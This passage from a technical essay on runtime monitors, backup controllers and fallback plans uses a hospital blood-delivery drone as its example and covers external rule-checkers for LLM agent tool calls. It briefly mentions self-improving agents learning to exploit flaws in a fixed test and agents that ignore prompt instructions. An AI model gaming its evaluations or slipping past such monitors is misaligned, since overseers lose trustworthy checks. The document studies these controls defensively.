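According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of Auto GCAS required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and it then prevents no collisions. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. From their choices, the designers concluded that an intervention is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be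 too late to avoid the ground.

The hospital can calculate how many false alarms its 99% on-time target allows. If 99.5% of flights would arrive on time without a monitor, and the monitor needlessly turns back 2% of them, about 97.5% arrive on time. To meet the target, the hospital must keep needless returns below about one flight in 200.

Flying more slowly reduces the number of interventions. At 8 m/s, the aircraft can come within about 84 m of a person before the backup takes over, instead of 134 m. But an 18 km route takes 20 minutes at 15 m/s and 37.5 minutes at 8 m/s, so flying slowly all the way would miss the 30-minute deadline. A good primary controller would slow the aircraft only near people.

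This is why the hospital needs a minimum delivery rate as well as a limit on close approaches. A monitor doesn't always reduce deliveries, since preventing a crash can also save a delivery. Whether the delivery is saved depends on what the aircraft does once the danger has passed, which is a separate design problem.

### Rules for software agents

The same trade-off appears with language-model agents, which act by calling software tools, for instance to issue refunds or delete files. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for writing rules about these calls. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can require the user to confirm any payment above a certain amount. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that software outside the agent intercept every call, allow low-risk ones, block unacceptable ones and send uncertain ones to a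 person. The check needs to be outside the agent because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of such rules and tried to reduce them. In its system, a language model translates a written policy into logical formulas, which people then check and complete. Under one formula, an agent may cancel an airline reservation only after checking that the customer has not flown any part of it. For each task, the agent writes a plan with explicit branches, and an automatic verifier checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules and cannot get stuck. A monitor also checks each tool call before it runs. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look for another path through the plan.

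They tested this on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service, and file and document handling, using four models. The 43 file and document tasks show the trade-off most clearly:

| Model and method | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without breaking a rule | Tasks with no violation, completed or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no monitor | 11.6% | 2.3% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec | 2.3% | 0% | 93.0% |
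| GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria | 11.6% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no monitor | 30.2% | 11.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria | 18.6% | 18.6% | 100% |

With GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec prevented most violations but reduced the number of completed tasks from five to one. These counts are small, and AgentSpec slightly increased completion with another model. Soteria did better because it gave blocked agents an alternative plan, but it still reduced Claude Opus 4.6's completed tasks from 13 to eight. That is an improvement if breaking the rules is unacceptable, since only five of the 13 were completed without breaking them. In airline service, the plans more than offset the effect of blocking, and the same model completed 88% of tasks with Soteria, compared with 64% without a monitor.

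Plans also help with obligations that a blocking monitor cannot enforce. For example, one rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. This is a liveness property, so no single call violates it and the monitor has nothing to block. Before the task starts, the verifier can check that every path in the plan that finishes successfully includes the reading step. A verified plan is not enough on its own, because an agent may depart from it. When He and colleagues removed the monitor and kept the verified plans, GPT-5.4-mini obeyed every rule on only 80% of airline tasks.

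The 100% figure is expected, because a monitor that blocks every call that would break a formula should score 100% whichever model it guards. The score doesn't measure whether the formulas capture the policy, and He and colleagues corrected some wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results. Still, the result suggests that a hospital could enforce a few dozen rules on a scheduling agent after some hours of work per policy, provided that someone who knows the policy checks the formulas.

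### Watching the assumptions

Every guarantee in this section depends on assumptions, some of which can be monitored during operation. Soteria monitors its assumptions about tools. If a tool returns a result that contradicts its description, the system aborts the task, because the plan's proof relied on that description.

The blood aircraft could measure its braking on every approach. If it usually slows at 4 m/s² and one day manages only 3.2, the proof still applies, because it assumes only 3, but the aircraft should fly more slowly until someone has inspected it. Waiting until braking falls below 3 m/s² would be too late, because the proof would no longer apply. Warnings therefore need stricter thresholds than the assumptions. If the proof assumes gusts of at most 15 m/s, for example, the monitor might issue a warning at 12 m/s.

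In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a similar use of "safety performance indicators". A self-driving car might aim to stay a metre away from pedestrians so that it never hits one. If one car often breaks the one-metre rule, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet often breaks it, the design or the argument for its safety is probably wrong.

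The monitor's inputs also need checks. A faulty navigation unit could indicate that an upright aircraft is upside down, and Auto GCAS's recovery would then fly the jet into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive if a system it relies on has failed. This is sensible when a pilot is on board to fly the jet. An uncrewed aircraft with the same rule would lose its protection when its sensors became unreliable, so it needs a second source of data or a backup controller that can work without the failed source.

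### How reliable the pair is

Suppose the primary controller mishandles one dangerous situation in 1,000, and the backup also mishandles one in 1,000. As with the separately written programs described earlier, the chance of both failing together is one in a million only if their failures are independent. Shared mistakes can make failures coincide, and so can difficult situations. If 1% of situations are difficult, and each system fails in 10% of those and never otherwise, each still fails in one situation in 1,000 overall. But even if the systems fail independently within the difficult situations, both fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000 situations, which is 100 times the one-in-a-million figure.

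Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this for pairs where one system, or channel, is very simple. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, whose main shutdown system has about 100,000 lines of code and could not plausibly be called free of faults. The second system is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no faults.

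They call a channel perfect if it would never fail in a way that matters, however long it ran. Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. Instead of asking how often B fails, they ask how likely it is that B is imperfect:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

The first step holds because a perfect B never fails. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The second step holds because B's perfection is a fact about its design that does not vary between situations. If we know A's failure rate, learning that B has a fault somewhere gives us no information about whether A will fail in a given situation. The same step would be wrong for B's failures, since a failure of B suggests that the situation is difficult and that A is more likely to fail too.

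In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and doubts about them can be linked. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood a requirement, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put such shared causes into a separate term C:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

They suggest plausible values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for A's failure and 10⁻² for B's imperfection, which give about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making B's imperfection a hundred times less likely would only reduce this to about 10⁻⁵, because C would remain. In that case, the engineers should spend their time on the shared requirements instead of on a better proof of B.

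Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) addressed linked doubts in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be only 85% confident in the much stronger claim that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands.

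For a monitor that watches a controller continuously, the bound becomes a rate:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P(monitor is imperfect),

where F is the controller's failure rate and M covers failures of parts that the two share. Suppose the blood aircraft's primary controller would come too close to someone once in 1,000 hours, and the probability that the monitor and backup are imperfect is 10⁻³. The product is one close approach per million hours, within the limit of two. But if both rely on one position sensor that gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 hours, the total is 11 per million hours, and no improvement to the monitor's software will help.

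The product also averages over our uncertainty about whether the monitor has a flaw, which we put at one chance in 1,000. Every aircraft in the fleet carries the same monitor, so if there is a flaw, they all have it, and in the worst case each aircraft comes too close once in 1,000 hours. A customer with 500 aircraft may care about that more than a customer with one.

A monitor that works perfectly can still cause harm if the rule it applies is wrong. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903 stalled several times. A monitor on board treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby observe that the monitor did exactly what its designers required. For the blood aircraft, a false alarm that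 cut the motors would be far worse than one that caused a detour, so the monitor should have to meet a much stricter standard before it may cut the motors.

### Monitors that rely on machine-learned perception

A monitor that keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area needs only the aircraft's position and a map, which conventional software can handle. A monitor that keeps the aircraft away from people needs their positions. If it gets these from the same neural network as the primary controller, it will miss anyone the network misses, such as a porter behind a trolley. Bloomfield and Rushby regard a monitor that relies on that network as impossible to assure, even if engineers have proved the monitor's code correct.

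In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching its classification of her among vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that relied on those predictions would not have detected the danger in time to brake.

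Giving the monitor its own sensors and a separately trained network helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the two failure rates. Some scenes are hard for any network, and the argument about perfection doesn't help because nobody can plausibly claim that a large network is perfect. A simple alternative is to brake for any solid object. This avoids classification but causes more false alarms. Simple sensors also fail, as the lidar readings in the two Amazon drone crashes showed.

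Bloomfield and Rushby favour layered monitors. The first uses machine-learned perception and handles most problems early and smoothly. The second is crude and conventionally verified, and acts only if the first has missed something. The guarantee depends entirely on the second monitor, while the first keeps the second's interventions rare enough to tolerate. Nuclear power stations use a similar arrangement, in which a limiting system usually prevents an expensive emergency shutdown. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also recommends Simplex for systems whose learned parts are too complex to verify completely. Simplex can compensate for a badly trained controller, but its monitor still needs reliable information about the world.

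Changing the task may be easier. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which needs no sophisticated perception if it has its own track. The blood aircraft could cruise at least 60 m above every roof and crane on its two surveyed routes. Nobody would then be within 30 m of it, and the monitor could enforce clearance using only position, height and an up-to-date map. The aircraft would need to detect people only near the two landing pads, which the hospitals can fence off.

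## Deciding what happens when the goal cannot be reached

When the backup controller stops the blood aircraft short of a crane, it prevents a crash but not a failed delivery. The aircraft is left hovering with samples on board and a draining battery. Its designers have to decide in advance what it does next, because whatever it does will use charge and may put someone at risk.

### Whether the system can stop

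A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a state where it can do little harm, usually by stopping. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault, because stopping would be dangerous. A warehouse robot can cut power to its wheels, but an airliner needs its flight controls until it has landed.

To tell which kind a mission needs, engineers can ask what would happen if each function stopped, how long the system would take to reach a safe state, and how long that state would stay safe. The answers may differ between functions in the same vehicle. The blood aircraft can carry on without the software that reads staff messages, but it needs its motors and flight computer while it is in the air.

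The time needed to reach a landing site affects how reliable the backup computer has to be. Suppose the main flight computer fails once in 1,000 hours and the backup once in 10,000, independently of each other. If a cleared landing site is always within four minutes, the backup fails before landing in about one of every 150,000 main computer failures, so the aircraft loses both computers about 7 times per billion flight hours. If the nearest site were three hours away, the rate would be 45 times as high. Adding landing sites may therefore be cheaper than buying a better computer.

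Spacecraft are an extreme case, because the crew may have nowhere to stop and nobody to help them. NASA's *HR-39*, a requirement for crewed space systems, requires the vehicle to be able to operate by itself any function "which, if lost, would result in a catastrophic event". NASA explains that communication may fail or the crew may be incapacitated, and the vehicle must then make itself safe without help from the crew or the ground. The accompanying guidance calls for backup systems that take over when a critical function develops a fault.

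For road vehicles, the usual fallback is a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as a "stable stopped" condition that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash (quoted in Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*). Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, and SAE does not present J3016 as a safety standard. A car stopped in a traffic lane may be in a minimal risk condition and still get hit from behind. For the blood aircraft, the equivalent is being on the ground at a cleared site with its motors off. Someone must also collect the samples before they spoil, but the definition does not cover this.

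### Arranging goals in tiers

An aircraft that can't deliver on time may still be able to deliver late or bring the samples home. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, show how to compute a strategy for a list of goals like this. Each goal must include everything the easier ones require, so "deliver late" and "return" can't simply go on the list as alternatives. The engineers can fix this by wording each tier as a minimum:

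| Tier | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 4 | Land at the destination within 30 minutes |
| 3 | Land at the destination |
| 2 | Land at either hospital |
| 1 | Land at any cleared site, including the hospitals |

The system must keep clear of people in every tier, so the engineers first remove any action that could bring it too close to them, as they did for a single goal.

At each moment, each tier is enforceable, pending or unsatisfiable. These statuses correspond to the winning, pending and losing values used earlier for a single goal. An adaptive strategy secures the highest enforceable tier. Among the ways of doing that, it chooses one that keeps the highest possible pending tier within reach. If a pending tier becomes enforceable, the strategy secures that tier instead.

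De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must clean an office and should preferably clean a laboratory behind security gates. The building manager may close the gates at any time. The adaptive strategy is to clean the office first, by a route that avoids the gates, and then the laboratory if the gates are open. With a best-effort strategy for the office alone, the robot may stop after cleaning the office. With one for both rooms, it may go to the laboratory first and get locked in before it cleans the office.

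To compute the strategy, a program solves the hostile and helpful games for each tier, then one more game for each pair of tiers. In this last game, it looks for states from which the system can be sure of the lower tier while the higher one stays possible. It starts with states where both goals are satisfied, and adds a state s to the set P if

∃ action a: (∃ response r: next(s, a, r) ∈ P) and (∀ response r: next(s, a, r) ∈ P ∪ D),

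where D contains the states in which the lower tier is certain but the higher one has become impossible. Four tiers have six pairs, and the work grows only with the square of the number of tiers. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an adaptive strategy always exists, though they ran no experiments.

Suppose the blood aircraft is two segments from home and three from its destination, and a cleared field lies one segment ahead on its route. As before, each segment uses one unit of charge in calm air and two in a strong wind. If all three sites are free:

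| Units left | Land at a cleared site | Reach either hospital | Deliver | Adaptive strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Certain | Certain | Certain | Continue |
| 4 or 5 | Certain | Certain | Possible | Return home |
| 3 | Certain | Possible | Possible | Land in the field |

With six units, the aircraft also takes the fastest permitted route if it might still arrive on time.

The second row shows a weakness of the adaptive strategy. With five units left, the aircraft could fly one segment ahead. In calm air it would then have four units for the last two segments, enough to guarantee delivery, and in a strong wind it could land in the field. If the wind is strong on only one segment in 100, this plan delivers 99% of the time and always lands safely. The adaptive strategy never delivers from this position, because it rules out any plan that could miss both hospitals. The tiers rank outcomes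 but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so the engineers have to decide how bad it is for samples to end up in a field. If it is only a nuisance, they can remove the hospital tier, and the aircraft will then fly ahead.

Tiers also help when circumstances change in flight. If the aircraft finds the pad blocked when it has six units left and needs up to four to return to the field, it can hover for two minutes at one unit a minute. If staff clear the pad in that time, delivery becomes certain and the aircraft lands. Otherwise it leaves for the field.

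The computed strategy ends when no tier can be satisfied any more. That may be acceptable for a cleaning robot, but an aircraft in flight still has to be controlled. The engineers therefore need to show that the lowest tier is enforceable from every state the aircraft can reach, which is the same problem as finding the states from which a backup controller can recover.

### Recognising that failure is likely

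The tiers help only if the aircraft correctly predicts how much charge it needs. One way to allow for wrong predictions is to add a margin based on past errors. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that puts such margins around a predicted path and triggers a safety override if the worst case within them breaks a requirement. Suppose the blood aircraft is predicted to land with 23% charge, and predictions were off by at most 5 percentage points on 95% of past flights. The worst case within that margin is 18%. If the hospital requires 20% at landing, the aircraft should divert now, while it still has a choice of sites.

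Other decisions involve no physical quantity, such as which pad a member of staff meant by "the usual one". A language model that interprets the message can assign a confidence to its interpretation. That confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 90% of interpretations given 90% confidence are correct. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that assigns 90% confidence to every interpretation may be perfectly calibrated but gives the aircraft no way to pick out the messages the model has misread. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar weakness in AI agents.

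### Asking for help

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence, however unreliable, into a rule for asking a person. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use it with robots that take instructions in ordinary language. For each instruction, a language model lists four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and assigns a confidence to each. For the blood aircraft, the method would work like this:

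1. Collect 99 past messages and record the correct interpretation of each.
2. Give each message a score of 1 minus the confidence the model had in the correct interpretation.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new message, keep every interpretation with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
5. If exactly one remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask a person to choose.

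If the model assigns 0.7 to the courtyard pad and 0.25 to the roof, both remain options and the aircraft asks which to use. If it assigns 0.9 to the courtyard pad, the aircraft goes there.

The correct interpretation remains in the set at least 90% of the time. If the new message is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of them it is no higher than the 90th smallest. In general, with N examples and a permitted failure rate ε, the cut-off is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and

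P(correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε.

This guarantee holds even if the model is badly overconfident, because its mistakes on the old messages lower the threshold, which makes it ask more often.

The probability is an average over the possible sets of examples, and an engineer has only one set. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a slightly stricter cut-off, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the set they drew. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on whole sequences, scoring each sequence by the lowest confidence assigned to any of its correct steps.

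They tested the method on real robots with a 2023 language model:

| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | On 58% of steps, in 92% of trials |
| Sorting toy food, never asking | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen tasks | 85% | 87% | 76% | In 67% of trials |
| Kitchen tasks, never asking | None | 62% | 51% | Never |

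Asking for help roughly doubled the completion rate in the first test. The kitchen robot chose a correct plan as often as guaranteed but completed only 76% of its tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and it assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the person answers correctly. With a weaker model, GPT-3.5, the method still found a correct plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases.

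These success rates are far too low for keeping clear of people, and higher rates need many more examples. With N labelled examples, the method can't usefully guarantee a failure rate below 1/(N + 1), because it would have to keep every option. A limit of one failure in 10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 examples. The guarantee also holds only on average. If 5% of messages arrive during emergencies, the method could cover 94% of ordinary messages and only 14% of emergency ones, and still reach 90% overall.

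New cases are also least likely to resemble old ones in an emergency. *When Environments Shift* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee may fail when conditions change, and uses a robust version that holds for any new conditions within a chosen distance of the old ones. *C-GRPO* (2026) limits how far the guarantee can fall using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. If that distance is 0.05, a 90% guarantee can fall to 85% at worst. In a test on a language model calibrated on school mathematics, coverage stayed well above the bound even for much harder science questions. That is encouraging, but the bound is low and easy to beat when conditions are very different. In practice, somebody has to know the distance, which nobody can measure for an emergency that has not happened yet.

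The system can also cause the change itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that adjusting a system's safety margins changes its behavior and therefore the errors it will make, which may invalidate the guarantee that the margins came from.

### Cruise, October 2023

A fallback can cause harm when the system misjudges its situation. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

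The fallback relied on the software to identify what kind of collision had happened. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the cars pulled out of traffic after many collisions and stayed where they were after others. The choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

This time the pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car. The engineering firm Exponent investigated for Cruise, which included the firm's report in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that locate collisions detected only her raised leg. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which called for pulling over, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car had already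 stopped in the outermost lane, where a pullover is supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

The car never recognised that someone was trapped. It stopped because her body made a wheel slip, and Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged this design. He argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help and not move until it knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath.

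Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and updated the collision detection. It says that with the update the car would have stayed still. Cruise also paused its driverless service and later announced a new post of chief safety officer. Bauranov (2026) recounts in *Crash Course for Robotaxis* that the company's first crash report left out the dragging, that California suspended its permit, and that General Motors eventually shut it down.

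Koopman's rule is sensible because waiting does little harm when the car has already stopped and moving may mean driving over someone. A conformal check might not have prevented the pullover, since a set of ordinary collisions would include few or no cases of a person under the front bumper. The blood aircraft needs a similar rule. If it lands hard, it should not take off again to free the pad until someone has confirmed that nobody is beneath it.

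### Waymo, December 2025

Waiting for help can also fail when many vehicles need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

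Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. On the day of a large power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had few cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The fallback thus depended on requests being rare enough for people to answer quickly.

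A small overload can cause long delays. In an invented example, 20 people each answer one request a minute, and cars send 25 requests a minute for an hour after a power cut. By the end, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one waits 15 minutes. Stopped cars also get in each other's way. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if the operator treats each car as independent.

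During the power cut, Waymo paused its service and told cars to park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards, it began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross unlit junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. The software change should reduce the number of confirmation requests, but cars will then cross more unlit junctions without confirmation, so Waymo needs evidence that they do so safely. It could also hire more staff, or have cars wait at the kerb instead of in a traffic lane.

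The blood aircraft has even less time to wait. It can stay above a blocked pad for two minutes, then must leave for the field whether or not anyone has answered. A fleet also needs enough space on the ground. If a storm closes the destination while six aircraft are on their way, and the field has room for two, landing in the field would work for any one aircraft but not for all six. The hospital should therefore have no more aircraft in the air than its cleared sites can take at once.

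## Keeping a guarantee when the system learns or changes

Cruise and Waymo changed their software after the failures in San Francisco. Each update addressed a known problem but also produced a version with no track record. Evidence covers the version that engineers tested, and a system that learns in service becomes a new version each time it learns. The hospital wants its aircraft to improve with experience, so its engineers must decide what may change and which evidence to renew after each change.

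### Freezing a version

*Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* (Rivera and Dietrich, 2020) reports that most aircraft developers who use machine learning plan to "freeze" a version that meets the requirements, test it heavily and certify it, so that the system does not learn in service. They then use data from its flights to help train the next version on the ground. Any change to the software requires recertification, which often takes years and costs millions of dollars, whereas some car makers update their software every couple of weeks. The delay can reduce safety, because a correction that would stop a whole fleet from repeating a mistake has to wait for approval.

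Frequent updates can also leave too little time for testing. The 299 on-time flights that support the blood aircraft's 99% claim take 15 days. If the hospital updated the software every two weeks, no version would complete them.

A change rarely cancels all the evidence, provided that the engineers have kept the parts of the system separate:

| Change to the blood aircraft | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to renew |
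|---|---|---|
| Retrained route planner | Proof about the monitor and backup controller | On-time rate |
| New camera software for the landing pad | Proof that the aircraft descends only when it believes the pad is clear | How often that belief is wrong |
| Heavier battery | The stopping-distance formula | Measured braking, and every distance calculated from it |

Old flight records can help too. Suppose the engineers feed the sensor data from 3,000 on-time flights into the new planner, and it gives exactly the same commands as the old one. Those flights would have gone the same way with the new planner, so they count as evidence for it. If a command differs, the recording can't show how the rest of that flight would have gone. The engineers must also use flights that the new planner did not learn from, or the test will be too easy.

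### Proving each change beneficial

A system designed to rewrite itself in service cannot be frozen. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design with a strict rule for such systems. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser interviewed Steunebrink about the design while Steunebrink was working on both it and AERA.

A Gödel machine runs two programs in parallel. The solver does the useful work, and the searcher looks for improvements to any part of the software, including itself. At the start, the searcher may make a change only if it has proved that the change is beneficial in the long run, as measured by a utility function that the designers supply. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the proof must show that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for another change. Because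 the comparison includes later alternatives, every change that passes is the best available, relative to the machine's assumptions.

This guarantee covers utility, which may not include safety. If the blood aircraft's utility function counted only deliveries, the searcher could correctly prove that a smaller clearance from people was beneficial. The designers would have to include the clearance requirement in the utility function, or require a separate proof that each change preserves that requirement.

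Steunebrink's doubts about describing the world accurately apply to these proofs too. In the project summary that accompanies Kumar's interview, he adds that finding worthwhile changes takes either great foresight or an intractable search, and that a machine may be unable to trust its own reasoning. By Löb's theorem, a formal system of the usual kind can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only for statements X that it already proves. A machine therefore can't prove that everything a successor proves in the same system is true, and it may trust its successors less with each rewrite.

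AI-written proofs have weakened the objection about proof search, but the assumptions behind a proof can still be false. Engineers can avoid much of the trust problem by keeping a small proof checker outside the machine, where the machine cannot rewrite it. The machine then has to prove specific facts about each change, and people take responsibility for trusting the checker.

### Letting experience decide

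AERA changes itself without prior proof. It adds small models when it detects something new, uses the reliable ones more often, and eventually discards those that predict badly. Nivel and colleagues keep the models small so that adding or replacing one has little effect on the rest of the system. In this approach, which Steunebrink calls experience-based AI, changes are tentative, fine-grained and reversible, and the system phases them in only as experience supports them.

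Learning from experience suits surroundings that nobody can describe in advance, but it gives no assurance about situations that differ from past ones. Nivel and colleagues expect the system to meet states that neither it nor its designers have seen before. They also assume that the environment stays stable long enough for the system to observe states and changes recurring. That assumption fails if the environment changes after the system has learned from it, whether because somebody is deceiving the system or because the season has changed.

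Suppose one of the blood aircraft's models predicts how quickly the aircraft can brake, and all 99 of its predictions so far have been right. By the reliability formula given earlier, it scores 99/100. Then ice forms on the rotors and every prediction is wrong. If the system discarded models that scored below 0.9, it would keep this one until the eleventh mistake. The aircraft could collide with something before then, and the engineers couldn't undo the collision by reversing a change to the software.

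To save memory, AERA deletes the models it has used least recently, so it could lose one that matters only in a rare emergency, such as a motor failure. A designer would have to protect such models or put the emergency response in a fixed backup controller.

### Replacing the proof with a test

Recent self-modifying AI agents mostly follow the experience-based approach, even when their names refer to Gödel. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls the proof requirement impractical and replaces it with experiments. A coding agent edits its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. Only versions that compile and can still edit code enter the archive from which later versions can descend. This condition preserves the agent's ability to change but does not make it safe.

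In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), an agent's score on a set of software problems rose from 20% to 50%. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) points out that such gains do not by themselves show that an agent is safe or has improved outside the tested tasks. If the test never changes, agents may also learn to exploit its flaws. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by improving the evaluators along with the agents and checking each new evaluator against known correct answers.

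Picking the best of many versions can produce an apparent improvement by luck. If 1,000 versions each have a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the best will probably solve about 66. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) similarly concludes that a better test score is not enough unless the range of systems the agent can become stays limited relative to the available data.

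*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) deals with repeated testing by limiting the total chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement. Without such a limit, if ten useless changes each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep the total chance within 5%, engineers could allow an error chance of 2.5% for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each change after that.

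If the hospital applied this scheme to its 99% delivery claim, the first update would need about 370 on-time flights in a row and the tenth about 990. The scheme also covers only the chosen measure. An update could improve deliveries while also increasing close approaches, so the hospital would need a separate test of clearance, or preferably a proof.

### What learning theory can promise

Learning theorists ask how much experience a system needs before anyone can rely on what it has learned. The usual answer takes the form of a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. Suppose a program learns a policy by trying actions in an environment whose probabilities it does not know. The guarantee is

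P(success rate of the learned policy ≥ best possible rate − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

"Approximately" refers to ε, the permitted shortfall, and "probably" to δ, the permitted chance of exceeding that shortfall because of an unlucky set of trials. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learned policy is at most one percentage point worse than the best one, with 95% confidence. The number of trials must depend only on ε, δ and the size of the problem, because the probabilities are unknown. The guarantee is relative to the best possible policy, so if no policy can deliver more than 60% of samples on time, a PAC learner may return one that delivers 59%.

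In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that such guarantees exist for a temporal-logic goal only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the run has met it. "Deliver within 30 minutes" meets this condition, but "eventually deliver" and "never come too close to anyone" do not.

Their explanation uses a machine with two buttons. One button leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens and the machine can try again. Always pressing the right button succeeds with probability 1, but until something happens, the learner can only guess which button that is. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

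N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

trials. For 95% confidence, that is 22 trials if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be smaller still, no number of trials is enough for every such machine. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing learning algorithms on this problem, and the number of trials they needed rose steeply as p fell.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved the same impossibility for the goal of staying safe forever. The difficulty is clearest with a constant chance of failure on each flight:

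| Chance of failure per flight | Chance that 1,000 flights are all safe | Chance that 10,000 flights are all safe | Chance of staying safe forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99% | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0 |

An aircraft that completes 1,000 safe flights could easily belong in any of these rows. If a learner must choose between a policy that never fails and one that almost never does, the wrong choice lowers its chance of success over unlimited time from 1 to 0, because any positive chance of failure on each trial makes eventual failure certain. For any number of trials, that chance could be so small that all the trials would probably be safe under either policy.

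### Ways around the impossibility

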